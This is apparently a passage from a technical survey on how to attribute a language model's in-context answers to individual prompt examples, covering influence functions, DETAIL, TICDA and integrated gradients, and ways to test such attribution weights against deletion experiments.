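With either group of examples alone, the model labels both tweets offensive. Subtracting B's output removes the bias the two groups share, so the mixture labels both tweets correctly. B's examples may all have correct labels, and the mixture depends on B even though B's output is the same for every tweet.

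Hong and colleagues' results suggest that something like this happens in practice. Their mixture reached 81.3% accuracy on offensive tweets with learned weights. When they trained it with only non-negative weights, the better of two versions reached 76.1%. When they trained it normally and then dropped the groups with negative weights, accuracy fell to 74.5%, close to the 73.4% for equal weights. Most of the benefit of learning the weights therefore depended on the negative ones.

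A negative weight also doesn't mean an example pushes the ordinary model away from its label. The minus sign comes from the formula that combines the runs, which isn't used with a single prompt. The sign may even be undetermined, as the 1.5 and −0.5 case shows.

### Similarity, correctness and usefulness

Learning weights from accuracy is a way to try to measure directly how useful each example is. This takes more work than assuming that examples are useful if they resemble the query, as Khalifa and colleagues did, or if their labels are correct. Two studies from 2026 found that neither assumption is reliable.

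The film reviews that Qiu and colleagues edited were correct and very similar to the originals, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92, but they lowered accuracy. A weight based on similarity would probably be almost the same for a review and its edited version. The researchers also added irrelevant numbers to worked maths problems without changing the solutions. On the harder of two problem sets, Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 50.5% to 28.2% when all 16 examples contained irrelevant numbers, while the 13-billion-parameter version stayed at about 56%.

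The same examples can help with other queries. When Qiu and colleagues edited the test reviews in the same way, replacing all the ordinary examples with edited ones raised accuracy in 11 of 15 models. Llama-3.1-70B rose from 80.8% to 95.8%, compared with 81.8% with no examples. Llama-2-7B rose from 48.0% to 88.7%, still below the 93.6% it scored with no examples.

Qiu and colleagues offer a simple model of this. They give each example an abstract weight *w*, which stands for its influence and not for attention. If *m* is the total weight of the edited examples and *R* is the expected error, the utility of one edited example is approximately

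$$-\,\frac{w\,(1-m)}{1-w}\cdot\frac{dR}{dm}$$

The fraction grows with the example's weight and is never negative, so the sign comes from the last term. That term is positive if more edited evidence raises the error, as with ordinary queries, and negative if it lowers the error. A large weight therefore makes an example's effect larger, whether good or bad.

In the robot study by Li and colleagues, every candidate demonstration showed the task being tested, and choosing the five most similar to the current scene was no better than choosing five at random. Among random sets of five, the average rank correlation between a set's similarity and its success rate was only 0.10. Similarity did help to identify the right task when scenes differed. When the researchers mixed demonstrations of two tasks with different scenes, the five most similar always came from the right task, but only about half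 did when the two tasks shared a scene.

These results come from one robot model, which in every condition still used similarity to retrieve individual frames from the chosen demonstrations. The advantage of choosing demonstrations by measured utility rather than similarity also shrank as the set grew. On seven tasks, it was 12.9 points for sets of three, 11.8 for sets of five and 0.7 for sets of ten.

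Testing whole sets of demonstrations gave most of that advantage without scoring each demonstration. Li and colleagues tried ten random sets of five, ran the robot ten times with each and kept the set with the most successes. The success rate on the seven tasks was 73.8%, compared with 65.7% when demonstrations were chosen by similarity and 77.5% when they were chosen by individual scores. Estimating the individual scores took six times as many runs.

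## Influence functions and gradients applied to the prompt

Leave-one-out requires a new run of the model for every example. The influence function is a shortcut that statisticians use for a similar problem. It estimates how a fitted model would change if one data point were missing, without refitting the model.

### The classical influence function

Koh and Liang brought influence functions into machine learning in 2017. Suppose training has found the parameters that minimize the average loss over *n* data points. At that minimum, the gradients of the individual losses, meaning their slopes for each parameter, add up to zero. Giving one data point *z* a little extra weight *ε* upsets this balance, and the parameters have to move to restore it:

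$$\theta_\epsilon \approx \hat\theta - \epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z)$$

*H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves, and the parameters move less in directions where the curve is steep. The loss on a query *z* with the subscript *q* then changes according to how far the parameters move along the query's own gradient. Per unit of extra weight, the change is

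$$I(z, z_q) = -\nabla\ell(z_q)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z)$$

Removing the data point means changing its weight by −1/*n*, so the estimated change in the query's loss is −*I*/*n*. The Hessian is the same for every data point, so the hard part of the calculation is done once and each further score takes little computation.

The formula assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training has reached it, and that the loss around it is close to a simple bowl shape. Simple models such as logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meet these conditions fairly well, but deep networks generally don't.

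### Fragile estimates in deep networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with the results of retraining. They began with networks trained on the Iris flower dataset, which were small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between the two was 0.97 when training penalized large parameters and 0.508 when it didn't. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also made the estimates worse. Each comparison used one test point and about a sixth of a small dataset, so the exact figures are uncertain. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, re-examined these experiments because the reason for the fragility was still unclear.

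Influence function estimates may differ from retraining results because the two measure different things. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced most of the gap to three differences. A network retrained from scratch may end up at a different minimum. The damping term that researchers add to make the Hessian invertible keeps the new parameters close to the old ones. And if training stopped early, retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.

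Bae and colleagues defined another target, the proximal Bregman response function, which is roughly the effect of removing a data point while keeping the network's parameters and predictions close to what they were. Influence estimates matched this target well. For most networks, the remaining errors were at least ten times smaller than the three differences.

Later work has largely accepted this change of target. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the new target for language models, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) checks its estimates against that target instead of against retraining. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the original formula is undefined for many modern networks because their Hessian has no usable inverse. An influence score for a deep network can therefore estimate the new target accurately and still fail to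 predict what would happen without the data point.

### Examples that change no parameters

The examples in a prompt don't change the model's parameters, so the formula has nothing to measure.

Some researchers choose examples by calculating how training on each one would affect the model's loss on the query. Askari, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Indirect In-Context Learning Using Influence Functions*, did this with either a small model fine-tuned on the candidate examples or gradients from the large model. They acknowledge that a language model's loss doesn't meet the assumptions behind influence functions, but found that the scores worked well in practice.

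M.S., Van and Wu (2024), in *In-Context Learning Demonstration Selection via Influence Analysis*, avoided the large model's Hessian because of the fragility results. They trained a small classifier on a language model's embeddings of the candidate texts and put the most influential texts from each class in the prompt. The classifier processes each text separately, before the prompt is built, so its scores can't show how a model used the examples together. Both methods aim to find useful examples, but neither measures how much a model relies on them.

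### A ridge regression on the hidden states

*DETAIL* (2024) solves the problem by fitting a second, much simpler model that does have parameters to change. It runs the language model once on the whole prompt and takes one hidden state, an internal vector, for each example. It then predicts the examples' labels from these vectors with a ridge regression, a linear model fitted with a penalty on large coefficients. Removing an example from the regression changes the coefficients, so the influence function applies.

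The choice of a regression comes from theoretical work showing that simplified transformers can perform steps of gradient descent on a regression problem during the forward pass. A real language model might do something similar, but a regression can be fitted to almost any set of vectors, so a good fit doesn't show that the model uses one.

TICDA applies the same idea to tabular foundation models. Benihaddadene and colleagues choose the coefficients *B* that minimize

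$$\tfrac12\sum_j \|B^\top m_j - y_j\|^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|B\|^2$$

where *m* is an example's hidden state, *y* its label and *λ* the strength of the penalty. The residual *r* is the regression's prediction minus the label. The score of example *i* for query *q* is

$$s_{iq} = (m_q^\top H^{-1} m_i)\,(r_q^\top r_i), \qquad H = \sum_j m_j m_j^\top + \lambda I$$

The first factor measures how similar the hidden states of the example and the query are, discounting directions that many examples share. The second is positive when the regression makes errors in the same direction on both. If the states are similar and the errors point the same way, giving the example more weight would reduce both errors, so a positive score means the example helps.

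Suppose three examples have one-dimensional hidden states of 1, 1 and 2 and labels of 1, 1 and 0, and the penalty is 1. Then *H* is 1 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 7, and the coefficient is (1 + 1 + 0)/7, or about 0.29. The query has a hidden state of 1 and a label of 1, so its prediction is 0.29 and its residual is −0.71.

| Example | State | Label | Residual | Score | Change in query loss after refitting without it |
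|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.71 | +0.073 | +0.092 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.71 | +0.073 | +0.092 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | +0.57 | −0.117 | −0.200 |

For example 1, the score is (1 × 1/7) × (−0.71 × −0.71), which is 0.073. The scores have the right signs, since losing example 1 or 2 would worsen the result on the query and losing example 3 would improve it. But they are too small in magnitude, especially for example 3, because they extrapolate from a tiny change in weight to complete removal.

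The error depends on the example's leverage *h*, which measures how strongly the regression's prediction for an example depends on that example's own label. With *a* for the first factor of the score, the exact change is

$$\Delta_{iq} = \frac{a}{1-h_i}\,r_q^\top r_i + \frac{a^2}{2(1-h_i)^2}\,\|r_i\|^2$$

Example 3 has a leverage of 4/7. The first term is therefore 7/3 times the score, or −0.272, and the second adds 0.073, which gives −0.200. Example 1 has a leverage of only 1/7, so its score is closer to the exact value. Every number in this formula comes from the original fit, so an analyst can calculate the exact effect on the regression with little extra computation.

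A score near zero can also be misleading. If the query had a state of 3.5, the regression would predict exactly 1, and its residual and every score would be zero. Yet refitting without example 3 would move the prediction to 2.33. The score measures the slope of the query's loss, which is zero when the prediction is exactly right, however much the prediction depends on an example. The calculation also needs a label for the query, so in ordinary use, when nobody knows the correct answer, the analyst would have to use the model's own answer.

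### DETAIL's results on language models

DETAIL mainly used prompts with 20 examples. It replaced the labels with arbitrary letters so that the model had to learn their meaning from the prompt. It took hidden states from the middle of the model, at the position just before each label.

In one experiment, ten of the 20 examples were removed from the prompt. Averaged over three language models and four text-classification datasets, accuracy was 43% without the ten highest-scoring examples, 56% after random removal, and 68% without the ten lowest-scoring examples. The scores clearly contain information about which examples the models rely on.

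However, these scores used the query's correct label. Examples with that label tend to score high because their residuals point the same way as the query's. Removing them makes other labels more common in the prompt, which can change the answer by itself. The researchers' illustration with handwritten digits fits this explanation. Removing the five highest-scoring examples took away most of the 0s, and the model then gave the wrong answer. Removing the examples that share the query's correct label, a much simpler rule, might have had a similar effect.

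Another experiment avoided this problem. The researchers calculated the scores on 20 separate validation queries, removed the ten lowest-scoring examples and tested the shorter prompt on 120 new queries. They did the same with integrated gradients.

| Dataset | DETAIL | Integrated gradients | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentences (Subj) | 74.7% | 65.8% | 65.4% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 60.7% | 45.8% | 46.9% |
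| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 55.5% | 44.2% | 45.7% |
| News topics (AG News) | 41.2% | 35.1% | 37.9% |

DETAIL did best on all four datasets, although its lead over random removal on AG News is so small that it could be due to chance. Calculating its scores took 5 to 10 seconds, compared with several minutes or more for integrated gradients.

Scores calculated on Vicuna-7B, an open model, also helped choose examples for GPT-3.5. With ten examples chosen by score, GPT-3.5's average accuracy was 71.5%, compared with 53.6% for randomly chosen ones. This transfer is useful in practice, but it weakens the case for interpreting the scores as reliance. The scores contain no information about GPT-3.5's hidden states, so they must reflect something about the examples that matters to both models, such as how typical or clear they are.

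The main experiments in *DETAIL* also don't compare the scores of individual examples with their leave-one-out effects. In prompts where four of the 20 labels were wrong, DETAIL was much better at finding the wrong ones than leave-one-out, which did little better than chance. DETAIL may therefore be useful for this task, but the result can't show that its scores agree with leave-one-out.

### Rank correlations on 38 tables

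Benihaddadene and colleagues made that comparison for two tabular models, TabDPT and TabICLv2, on 38 classification datasets, with at most 4,096 examples in the context.

TICDA's rank correlation with leave-one-out averaged 0.79 on TabDPT and 0.67 on TabICLv2. DemoShapley, run with only eight random orders, reached 0.91 and 0.65. TICDA took less than three seconds, while DemoShapley and leave-one-out took 100 to 1,000 times as long. DETAIL's correlations were −0.06 and −0.11, so its scores had essentially no relation to the leave-one-out effects.

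The published results also list 0.90 and 0.80 for leave-one-out itself. These figures almost certainly come from a separate test of finding examples with deliberately wrong labels, because leave-one-out is the reference for the rank correlations and would score exactly 1 on them.

DETAIL and TICDA fit the same regression, so their different results need an explanation. The main difference in the formulas is the penalty. TICDA uses only the example's own prediction error as its loss, but DETAIL adds the whole ridge penalty to the loss of every example. Its gradient for example *i* is therefore

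$$g_i = m_i r_i^\top + \lambda B$$

In this version, removing an example also removes the penalty from the regression, so the score combines the effects of both removals. In a table with 1,000 examples, the extra term *λB* is the same for every example and can be much larger than the part that differs between them.

In the case with three examples and a penalty of 1, this does little harm. Up to a constant factor, DETAIL's formula gives +0.026 for example 1 and −0.087 for example 3. With a penalty of 10, it gives +0.009 and +0.041, so example 3 seems the most helpful, although removing it would still lower the query's loss. TICDA's formula gives +0.048 and −0.027 with the same penalty, both with the correct sign.

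The comparison used a penalty of 10. Benihaddadene and colleagues attribute this setting to the DETAIL paper, but the DETAIL paper recommends 1.0 for language models in general and 0.000000001 for finding wrong labels. When a table has more rows than the hidden states have dimensions, a tiny penalty makes the extra term almost disappear, and the two formulas give nearly the same scores. DETAIL might therefore have done much better with another setting.

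It would be unfair to conclude from this test that DETAIL fails on tables, because a competing method's developers ran the test with a penalty that happens to make DETAIL's extra term large. Still, DETAIL was designed for 20 examples with thousands of dimensions each, so its settings may not carry over to thousands of examples with a few hundred dimensions each.

### Self-influence and query-influence

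TICDA produces two kinds of score, and the 0.67 belongs to the one that is less relevant to reliance. Self-influence treats each example as its own query. The formula then reduces to

$$T_i = h_i\,\|r_i\|^2$$

In the case with three examples, self-influence is 0.073 for examples 1 and 2 and 0.187 for example 3. Example 3 scores highest because its label fits the regression poorly relative to its leverage. Self-influence is useful for finding wrong labels, but it is the same whatever the user asks, so it can't support a claim that the model relied on example 3 for a particular answer.

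Query-influence comes closer to supporting such a claim, because it averages the score over a set of other queries and so estimates how much an example helps the model to predict them. On TabICLv2, its rank correlation with leave-one-out was only 0.33. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, this means that it puts about 61% of pairs of examples in the same order as leave-one-out, compared with 50% for guessing and about 74% for a correlation of 0.67.

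The two correlations may involve different leave-one-out effects. Benihaddadene and colleagues define leave-one-out by the change in the loss on a labelled query, but they don't state which queries they used for each comparison. For self-influence, the natural query is the removed row itself, and the positive correlation also suggests that they used it. Rows with wrong labels have high self-influence, and removing them should usually lower the loss on other queries, so a comparison with other queries would probably have given a negative correlation.

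If this interpretation is right, the 0.67 means TICDA predicts fairly well how much worse the model does on a row when that row isn't among its examples. That is a real effect of removing an example, but most users instead want to know which examples affected the answer for a new patient or loan.

The researchers also gave 20% of the examples in this test wrong labels, which makes some of the ranking easy. TICDA ranked a wrongly labelled example above a correctly labelled one 89% of the time, and leave-one-out did so 80% of the time. This shared tendency alone would produce a rank correlation of about 0.22. Most of the 0.67 must therefore come from agreement on how to rank examples within each group, but a table with clean labels might give a lower correlation.

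The score for a single query comes closest to showing that "the model relied on examples 3 and 7 for this answer", but its correlation with leave-one-out is not reported separately. Averaging over queries usually reduces noise, so the single-query score may well agree with leave-one-out less than the average does.

### Hidden states that stay fixed

TICDA is fast because it calculates the hidden states once and assumes that removing an example doesn't change the hidden states of the others. That assumption isn't quite right, as with KernelICL's embeddings.

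Benihaddadene and colleagues measured the error by removing single examples from four datasets and recomputing TabICL's states. The typical change was 2.9% of a state's length with 512 examples, 0.48% with 4,096 and 0.24% with 8,192. Removing a wrongly labelled example changed the states 1.6 to 1.8 times as much as removing a correctly labelled one.

A 0.5% change in the hidden states can matter because the effect of a single example shrinks as the table grows. If a prediction of 0.8 is a plain average of 4,096 labels, removing one label changes it by at most 0.0002. If the query's hidden state shrank by 0.5% while the regression's coefficients stayed the same, a prediction of 0.8 would fall by 0.004, 20 times as much. Real changes in the hidden states may point in directions that hardly affect the prediction, and a regression can give some examples far more influence than a plain average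 does. Still, the error has to be small relative to the effect of one example, and the percentages alone don't show that it is.

The check also covers only part of the model. In TabICLv2, TICDA takes the hidden states from before the layers where the query uses the examples. It then uses a regression in place of those layers, which may combine the examples quite differently than the regression does.

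The rank correlations are better evidence, because a full leave-one-out run includes every change inside the model. To separate the sources of error, a researcher could remove an example, recompute the hidden states and refit the regression. The resulting score would differ from TICDA's mostly because TICDA keeps the hidden states fixed, and the remaining difference from leave-one-out would come from using a regression in place of the model. The appendix to the TICDA paper describes this comparison but reports only how far the hidden states moved.

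Short prompts can make the method less accurate in two ways. One of 20 examples is a much larger part of the context, so removing it may change the other hidden states considerably. Also, a regression can fit 20 examples with 4,096 dimensions each almost perfectly unless the penalty is large, and their leverages are then close to 1. The correction factor 1/(1 − *h*) is 20 for a leverage of 0.95 and 100 for a leverage of 0.99, so two examples with similar scores could have very different effects. The exact formula removes this error but not the error from the changed hidden states. With so few examples, leave-one-out needs only 21 runs per query, so there is little reason to accept either error unless there are a great many queries.

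### Integrated gradients

Gradients can also be applied to the prompt without a regression. The model's output depends on the input vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, even though its parameters don't depend on the examples. The simplest score for a token is the size of the output's gradient with respect to that token's vector.

This can miss important tokens when the model is already sure of its answer. If "positive" has a probability of 0.999, tiny changes to any token will hardly move it. Integrated gradients therefore start from a baseline with no information, such as vectors of zeros, and move in a straight line to the actual prompt, adding up the gradients on the way:

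$$S_i = (x_i - x_i')^\top \int_0^1 \frac{\partial p\,(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here *p* is the probability of the answer, *x* is the actual input and *x′* is the baseline. An example's score is the sum of its tokens' scores.

Datta, Wang and colleagues reported in a 2025 workshop paper, *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*, that these scores reliably capture the influence of individual examples. But in the DETAIL experiment, choosing examples by integrated gradients worked about as well as choosing at random. In the TICDA experiment, the scores' rank correlation with leave-one-out on TabDPT was 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.35 across datasets, so it was probably negative on some of them.

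In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) tested attribution methods on prompts with one decisive example. In one of their tasks, "aa: aaaa" and "hh: hhhh" fit both doubling and adding two letters, and only "vvv: vvvvv" shows that the rule is adding two. They fine-tuned six models to solve such tasks, kept only the correct answers, and checked whether each method gave the decisive example one of the highest scores. Integrated gradients did worst of the three gradient methods on all six tasks. The plain gradient did better, and removing examples worked best overall.

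Ye and colleagues suggest the problem is the straight path from zeros to the input. For a single word, the points between zeros and "excellent" might correspond to weaker praise, such as "decent". But the points between zeros and a prompt with ten examples may represent a different task or no task at all, so the gradients collected there may have little to do with the actual prompt.

Ye and colleagues' test doesn't quite measure reliance, because the decisive example has the information needed to identify the rule, but the model doesn't always need it. Even removing the examples one by one often failed to identify the decisive one. In one task, Gemma-2 2B followed the same rule by default when the decisive example was missing, answering 98% of the questions correctly when that rule was right and 0.5% when the other rule was right. Removal ranked the decisive example first in 56% of cases.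 Ye and colleagues treat the remaining cases as a limitation of the method, but if the model would have given the same answer without the decisive example, a low score for that example is correct.

The choice of baseline may explain part of the disagreement. Ye and colleagues got consistently better results on Gemma-2 2B with a baseline of zeros than with one of padding tokens, which are meaningless filler. Benihaddadene and colleagues used padding. Datta and colleagues report that the prompt's format also seems to matter. The studies also judged the scores in different ways, using the accuracy of a shortened prompt, leave-one-out effects or a planted example. But changing the baseline didn't make integrated gradients competitive in Ye and colleagues' tests, and most published evidence is against using them to score examples without a check.

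Adding up token scores can introduce its own errors. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) found that integrated gradients scored tokens fairly evenly across positions but gave full stops higher scores than commas. If this happened in a prompt, an example with many short sentences could get a higher score because of its punctuation.

Datta and colleagues also found that later examples generally got higher scores, in line with results from other methods. The language model may depend more on later examples, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that such a pattern can come from the model, from the explanation method or from both. A researcher can test this by putting the same example at several positions and measuring the effect of removing it from each. If the example's score rises towards the end of the prompt but the effect of removing it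 doesn't, the pattern comes from the method.

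## Testing a set of weights against interventions

A list of example weights often comes with no evidence of how well the method that produced it works on the model in question. Anyone who can rerun the model can test the list, even without knowing the method.

The following prompt is an illustration with made-up numbers. Its examples are customers' messages with invented labels, "velp" for money and "torm" for deliveries. For the query "I was charged two times for one order", the model gives "velp" a probability of 0.90. An analyst has assigned weights to the eight examples and claims that the model relied on examples 3 and 7.

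| Example | Weight | Similarity to query | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The parcel arrived in a torn box: torm | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| 2. The courier never rang the bell: torm | 0.04 | 0.22 | −0.02 |
| 3. You charged my card twice: velp | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| 4. My order went to the wrong street: torm | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| 5. The van came a day late: torm | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
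| 6. The price went up at checkout: velp | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 7. There are two payments on my statement: velp | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| 8. My discount code did nothing: velp | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.11 |

The leave-one-out effect here is the fall in the probability of "velp" when the tester deletes that example.

### Writing the claim as a prediction

The analyst might mean that deleting either example 3 or example 7 alone would clearly lower the probability of "velp". That is true of example 3, but deleting example 7 lowers the probability by only 0.01. Or the analyst might mean that deleting both would lower it more than deleting any other pair, but the table doesn't show whether that is true. For others to be able to check the claim, the analyst has to specify the query, the change to the prompt, the output to measure and the expected result.

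These choices matter even when every calculation is exact. Li, Zhao and colleagues (*Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, 2026) studied how training examples influence a simple classifier of clothing images, for which they could calculate the effects accurately. Ranking the examples by their effect on the query's loss gave significantly different results from ranking them by their effect on its logit. The rankings also differed between removing an example and giving it extra weight. They conclude that a score should only be compared with a reference that measures the same thing. If the analyst's weights are meant to explain the logit of "velp", a poor match with changes in accuracy doesn't refute them.

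### Rank correlation with leave-one-out effects

The next step is to check whether the examples with larger weights also have larger effects on the same query. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. If *d* is the difference between an example's two ranks and there are no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

In the illustration, the squared differences add up to 32, so the correlation is 1 − 192/504, or 0.62. Example 7 accounts for 25 of the 32, because it ranks second by weight and seventh by effect.

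With only eight examples, a random order would do at least this well about 6% of the time, so the test needs more queries. Fifty queries take 450 runs, nine for each. The tester calculates the correlation between weights and effects separately for each query, then averages the correlations. If the queries were independent, the average for random weights would usually fall within about 0.1 of zero.

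An average near zero means the weights don't rank the examples by their individual effects. The weights could still identify a group of examples the model relies on, because leave-one-out tests can miss examples that substitute for each other.

### Removing examples from both ends of the list

To test groups, the tester deletes the examples with the highest weights together, then does the same with the lowest, and compares both results with random deletions of the same size. In the illustration, deleting two examples gives these probabilities of "velp":

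| Deleted examples | Probability of "velp" |
|---|---|
| Two highest weights (3 and 7) | 0.52 |
| Two "velp" examples, average over all pairs | 0.68 |
| Any two examples, average over all pairs | 0.78 |
| Two "torm" examples, average over all pairs | 0.86 |
| Two lowest weights (1 and 2) | 0.90 |

The fair comparison for 0.52 is 0.68, not 0.78, because both top examples have the label "velp", and deleting any two examples with that label tends to lower its probability. Deleting the top pair, examples 3 and 7, still lowers it more. The drop is 0.38, much larger than 0.21, the sum of their separate effects, so the model seems to rely on example 7 when example 3 is missing. The analyst's claim is therefore right about the pair but wrong if it means that the answer depended on each example individually.

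Removing more examples in order of weight would ruin the test, because the four highest weights belong to the four "velp" examples, and without them the model would never have seen the word "velp".

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* defines two such measures under their standard names. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction after removing the top-ranked features, and sufficiency is the drop when only those features remain. Sufficiency is hard to use here because, if only examples 3 and 7 remain, the prompt contains only one label and the model will probably repeat it whatever the query is. The tester would also have to keep some "torm" examples.

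With longer lists, the tester can plot the output against the number of examples removed. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does this for the steps of a model's reasoning. Because the texts differ in length, it converts the number of steps removed to a fraction, averages the curves for fractions up to 20%, and summarizes the result as an area. Producing these curves takes more computation than calculating the scores being tested.

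Both the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring examples need testing, because a method can identify one group correctly and not the other. *DETAIL* tested Llama-2-13B on classifying sentences as subjective or objective, using 20 in-context examples. Accuracy was 57.0% without the ten highest-scoring examples, 57.5% without ten random ones and 70.0% without the ten lowest-scoring ones. For this model and dataset, the scores identified examples that the model did better without, but the highest-scoring examples were no more necessary than random ones. On a set of film reviews, compared with removing random examples, removing the highest-scoring ones lowered accuracy and removing the lowest-scoring ones raised it by a similar amount.

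Attention weights can't be negative, so removing the examples with the smallest weights should change the result little. With signed scores, the lowest-scoring examples are the ones that supposedly do harm, so removing them should improve the result. *LoRIF* (2026), a method for scoring training data, therefore ranks examples by their signed score, not its absolute value. Removing the 128 highest-scoring training examples increased GPT-2 small's perplexity, a measure of its prediction error, by about 0.9, while removing the 128 lowest-scoring ones reduced it by less than 0.1.

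Even accurate leave-one-out effects can fail this test, because removing some examples changes the effects of the others. When Benihaddadene and colleagues removed the table rows with the lowest scores, leave-one-out worked well if 20% of the labels were wrong but not if 40% were. The most reliable version of TICDA removed 5% of the rows at a time and recalculated the scores after each step. A poor removal curve may therefore mean that a fixed ranking fails for large deletions, even if the scores are accurate for single examples.

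### Planting an example with a known effect

Nobody knows in advance how much a model relies on an ordinary example, but a tester can plant one that the model needs in order to give a particular answer. Suppose example 2 becomes "The app froze at login: quen", and the new query is "I can't sign in on my phone". No other example contains "quen", so the model is very unlikely to answer "quen" unless it uses example 2.

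Suppose deleting the planted example lowers the probability of "quen" from 0.85 to almost zero. If the weights show which examples the model relies on, the planted example should have the largest weight. If its weight is only 0.07, the sixth largest of the eight, then a small weight doesn't show that the model ignored an example. The tester should also move the planted example to check whether position affects its weight. If its weight rises to 0.22 when it is seventh in the prompt, but deleting it has the same effect as before, the weights partly reflect position.

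The effect of deletion may really change with position, though. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) tested four small models on two tasks that the models could only guess at without examples. In one, the models had to work out which arithmetic operation an unfamiliar symbol stood for. In the other, they had to translate made-up words such as "blimontar glemorax" (red hat). Changing one example's answer to follow a different rule lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58. The size of the drop depended on the altered example's position in the prompt.

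When the altered example made a model switch from a right answer to a wrong one on the arithmetic task, the new answer followed the altered example's rule 81% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B. A tester can therefore detect reliance on that example by checking whether wrong answers follow its rule, even if the service doesn't reveal probabilities.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to training data in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They trained a language model on invented facts, such as functions that always return a certain word, and checked whether scoring methods could find the documents that taught each fact. They also added distractor documents that looked like the test question but contained nothing relevant to it. These reduced the success of TRAK, a widely used gradient method, almost to zero.

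A distractor in the prompt could be "I can't find my phone order: torm". It shares several words with the query about signing in but gives no information about "quen". If it gets more weight than the planted example, the weights may reflect shared wording.

Knowing the right documents also helped Yu and colleagues find out why the methods failed. Gradient methods usually start from the loss −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct token. Its gradient is related to the gradient of the negative log-odds by

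$$\nabla\bigl(-\log p\bigr) = (1-p)\,\nabla\Bigl(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Bigr)$$

When a token's probability *p* is 0.99, the gradient of its log-probability is only a hundredth of the gradient of its log-odds. Tokens that state a fact the model has learned well therefore add almost nothing to the usual gradient score, and averaging over the whole document reduces their influence further. In one test with distractors, a simple gradient method found 1% of the right documents. Using log-odds raised this to 35%, and also averaging only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised it to 100%. Gradient scores for examples in a prompt could fail in the same way, but this study didn't test them.

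A method that passes the planting test can find an example that the model's output depends on entirely. It may still be unable to rank eight ordinary examples with small, overlapping effects, so failing the test is more informative than passing it.

### Adding a duplicate

Adding an exact copy of an example to the prompt changes how much weight that example should get. If the weights are meant to show the effect of deleting each example, the weights of both copies should fall to almost zero. If they are meant to divide credit among the examples, the two copies' weights should add up to roughly the weight the example had before it was copied.

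Suppose the tester adds a copy of example 3 and finds that deleting one copy barely matters, while deleting both still lowers the probability by 0.20. If the weights come from one attention head and its dot products don't change, each copy gets a weight of 0.24/1.24, or about 0.19. Their combined weight rises from 0.24 to 0.39, although their joint effect hasn't changed. The weights therefore don't reliably measure either the effect of deleting one copy or the effect of deleting both. This follows from the softmax, so it can happen even if the head was the right one to examine.

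The copy also adds another "velp" label. As a control, the tester can add a different "velp" example and see how much of the change comes from the label alone.

Repetition also made rankings worse in the experiment by Yu and colleagues. They increased the number of documents that taught each fact from 1 to 50 and measured what share of them appeared at the top of the list. The share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC, an approximation of the influence function. Each of 50 interchangeable documents could reasonably get a low score, but they should still rank above documents about other facts.

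### Comparing with simple rivals

Weights that predict deletion effects may still add nothing to what someone could guess without looking inside the model. In the illustration, the weights have a correlation of 0.62 with the leave-one-out effects. Ranking the examples by position, latest first, gives only 0.31, but ranking them by similarity to the query also gives 0.62.

The two rankings disagree only about example 5, which the weights put above examples 4 and 1 and similarity puts below both. Example 5 has a smaller effect than example 4 and a larger one than example 1, so the weights are right about example 1 and similarity is right about example 4. This query therefore doesn't show which ranking is better, and the tester should look for queries on which they differ more. Until then, the results don't support the claim that the weights reveal something about the model that the text alone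 doesn't.

Equal weights are another useful baseline, because if they predicted the effects better, a user would be better off assuming that all the examples mattered equally. They give no ranking, so the comparison has to use the sizes of the effects. The eight effects add up to 0.47. Multiplying each weight by 0.47 gives predictions with the right total, and these are off by 0.037 on average. Predicting the same effect for every example is off by 0.051 on average, so the weights do better than equal weights, though not by much.

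Competing methods do better on some tests than on others. BM25, a word-matching formula used by search engines, did well throughout Yu and colleagues' function experiments, where most gradient methods failed. The invented function names were unique, so matching words was enough to find the right documents. *DATE-LM* (2025) reports that word matching and similarity of internal representations had often beaten attribution methods in earlier tests of this kind. It consistently altered the facts in its own data to break the overlap in wording, which made the comparison fairer.

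In *DETAIL*'s removal tests, by contrast, using text similarity to choose which examples to remove gave accuracies within about 3 points of random removal on all four datasets, and so did using attention weights. DETAIL's own scores did better than both, so they contained information that neither the wording nor the attention weights captured in that test.

### Why finding wrong labels is a poor test

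Researchers often test scores by giving some examples wrong labels and checking whether the scores pick out those examples. This is convenient because the researchers know which labels are wrong. But if someone wrongly labels "The courier never rang the bell" as "velp", a person who reads the prompt will notice the mistake without running the model. That person would get a perfect result on the test without knowing which examples the model relied on.

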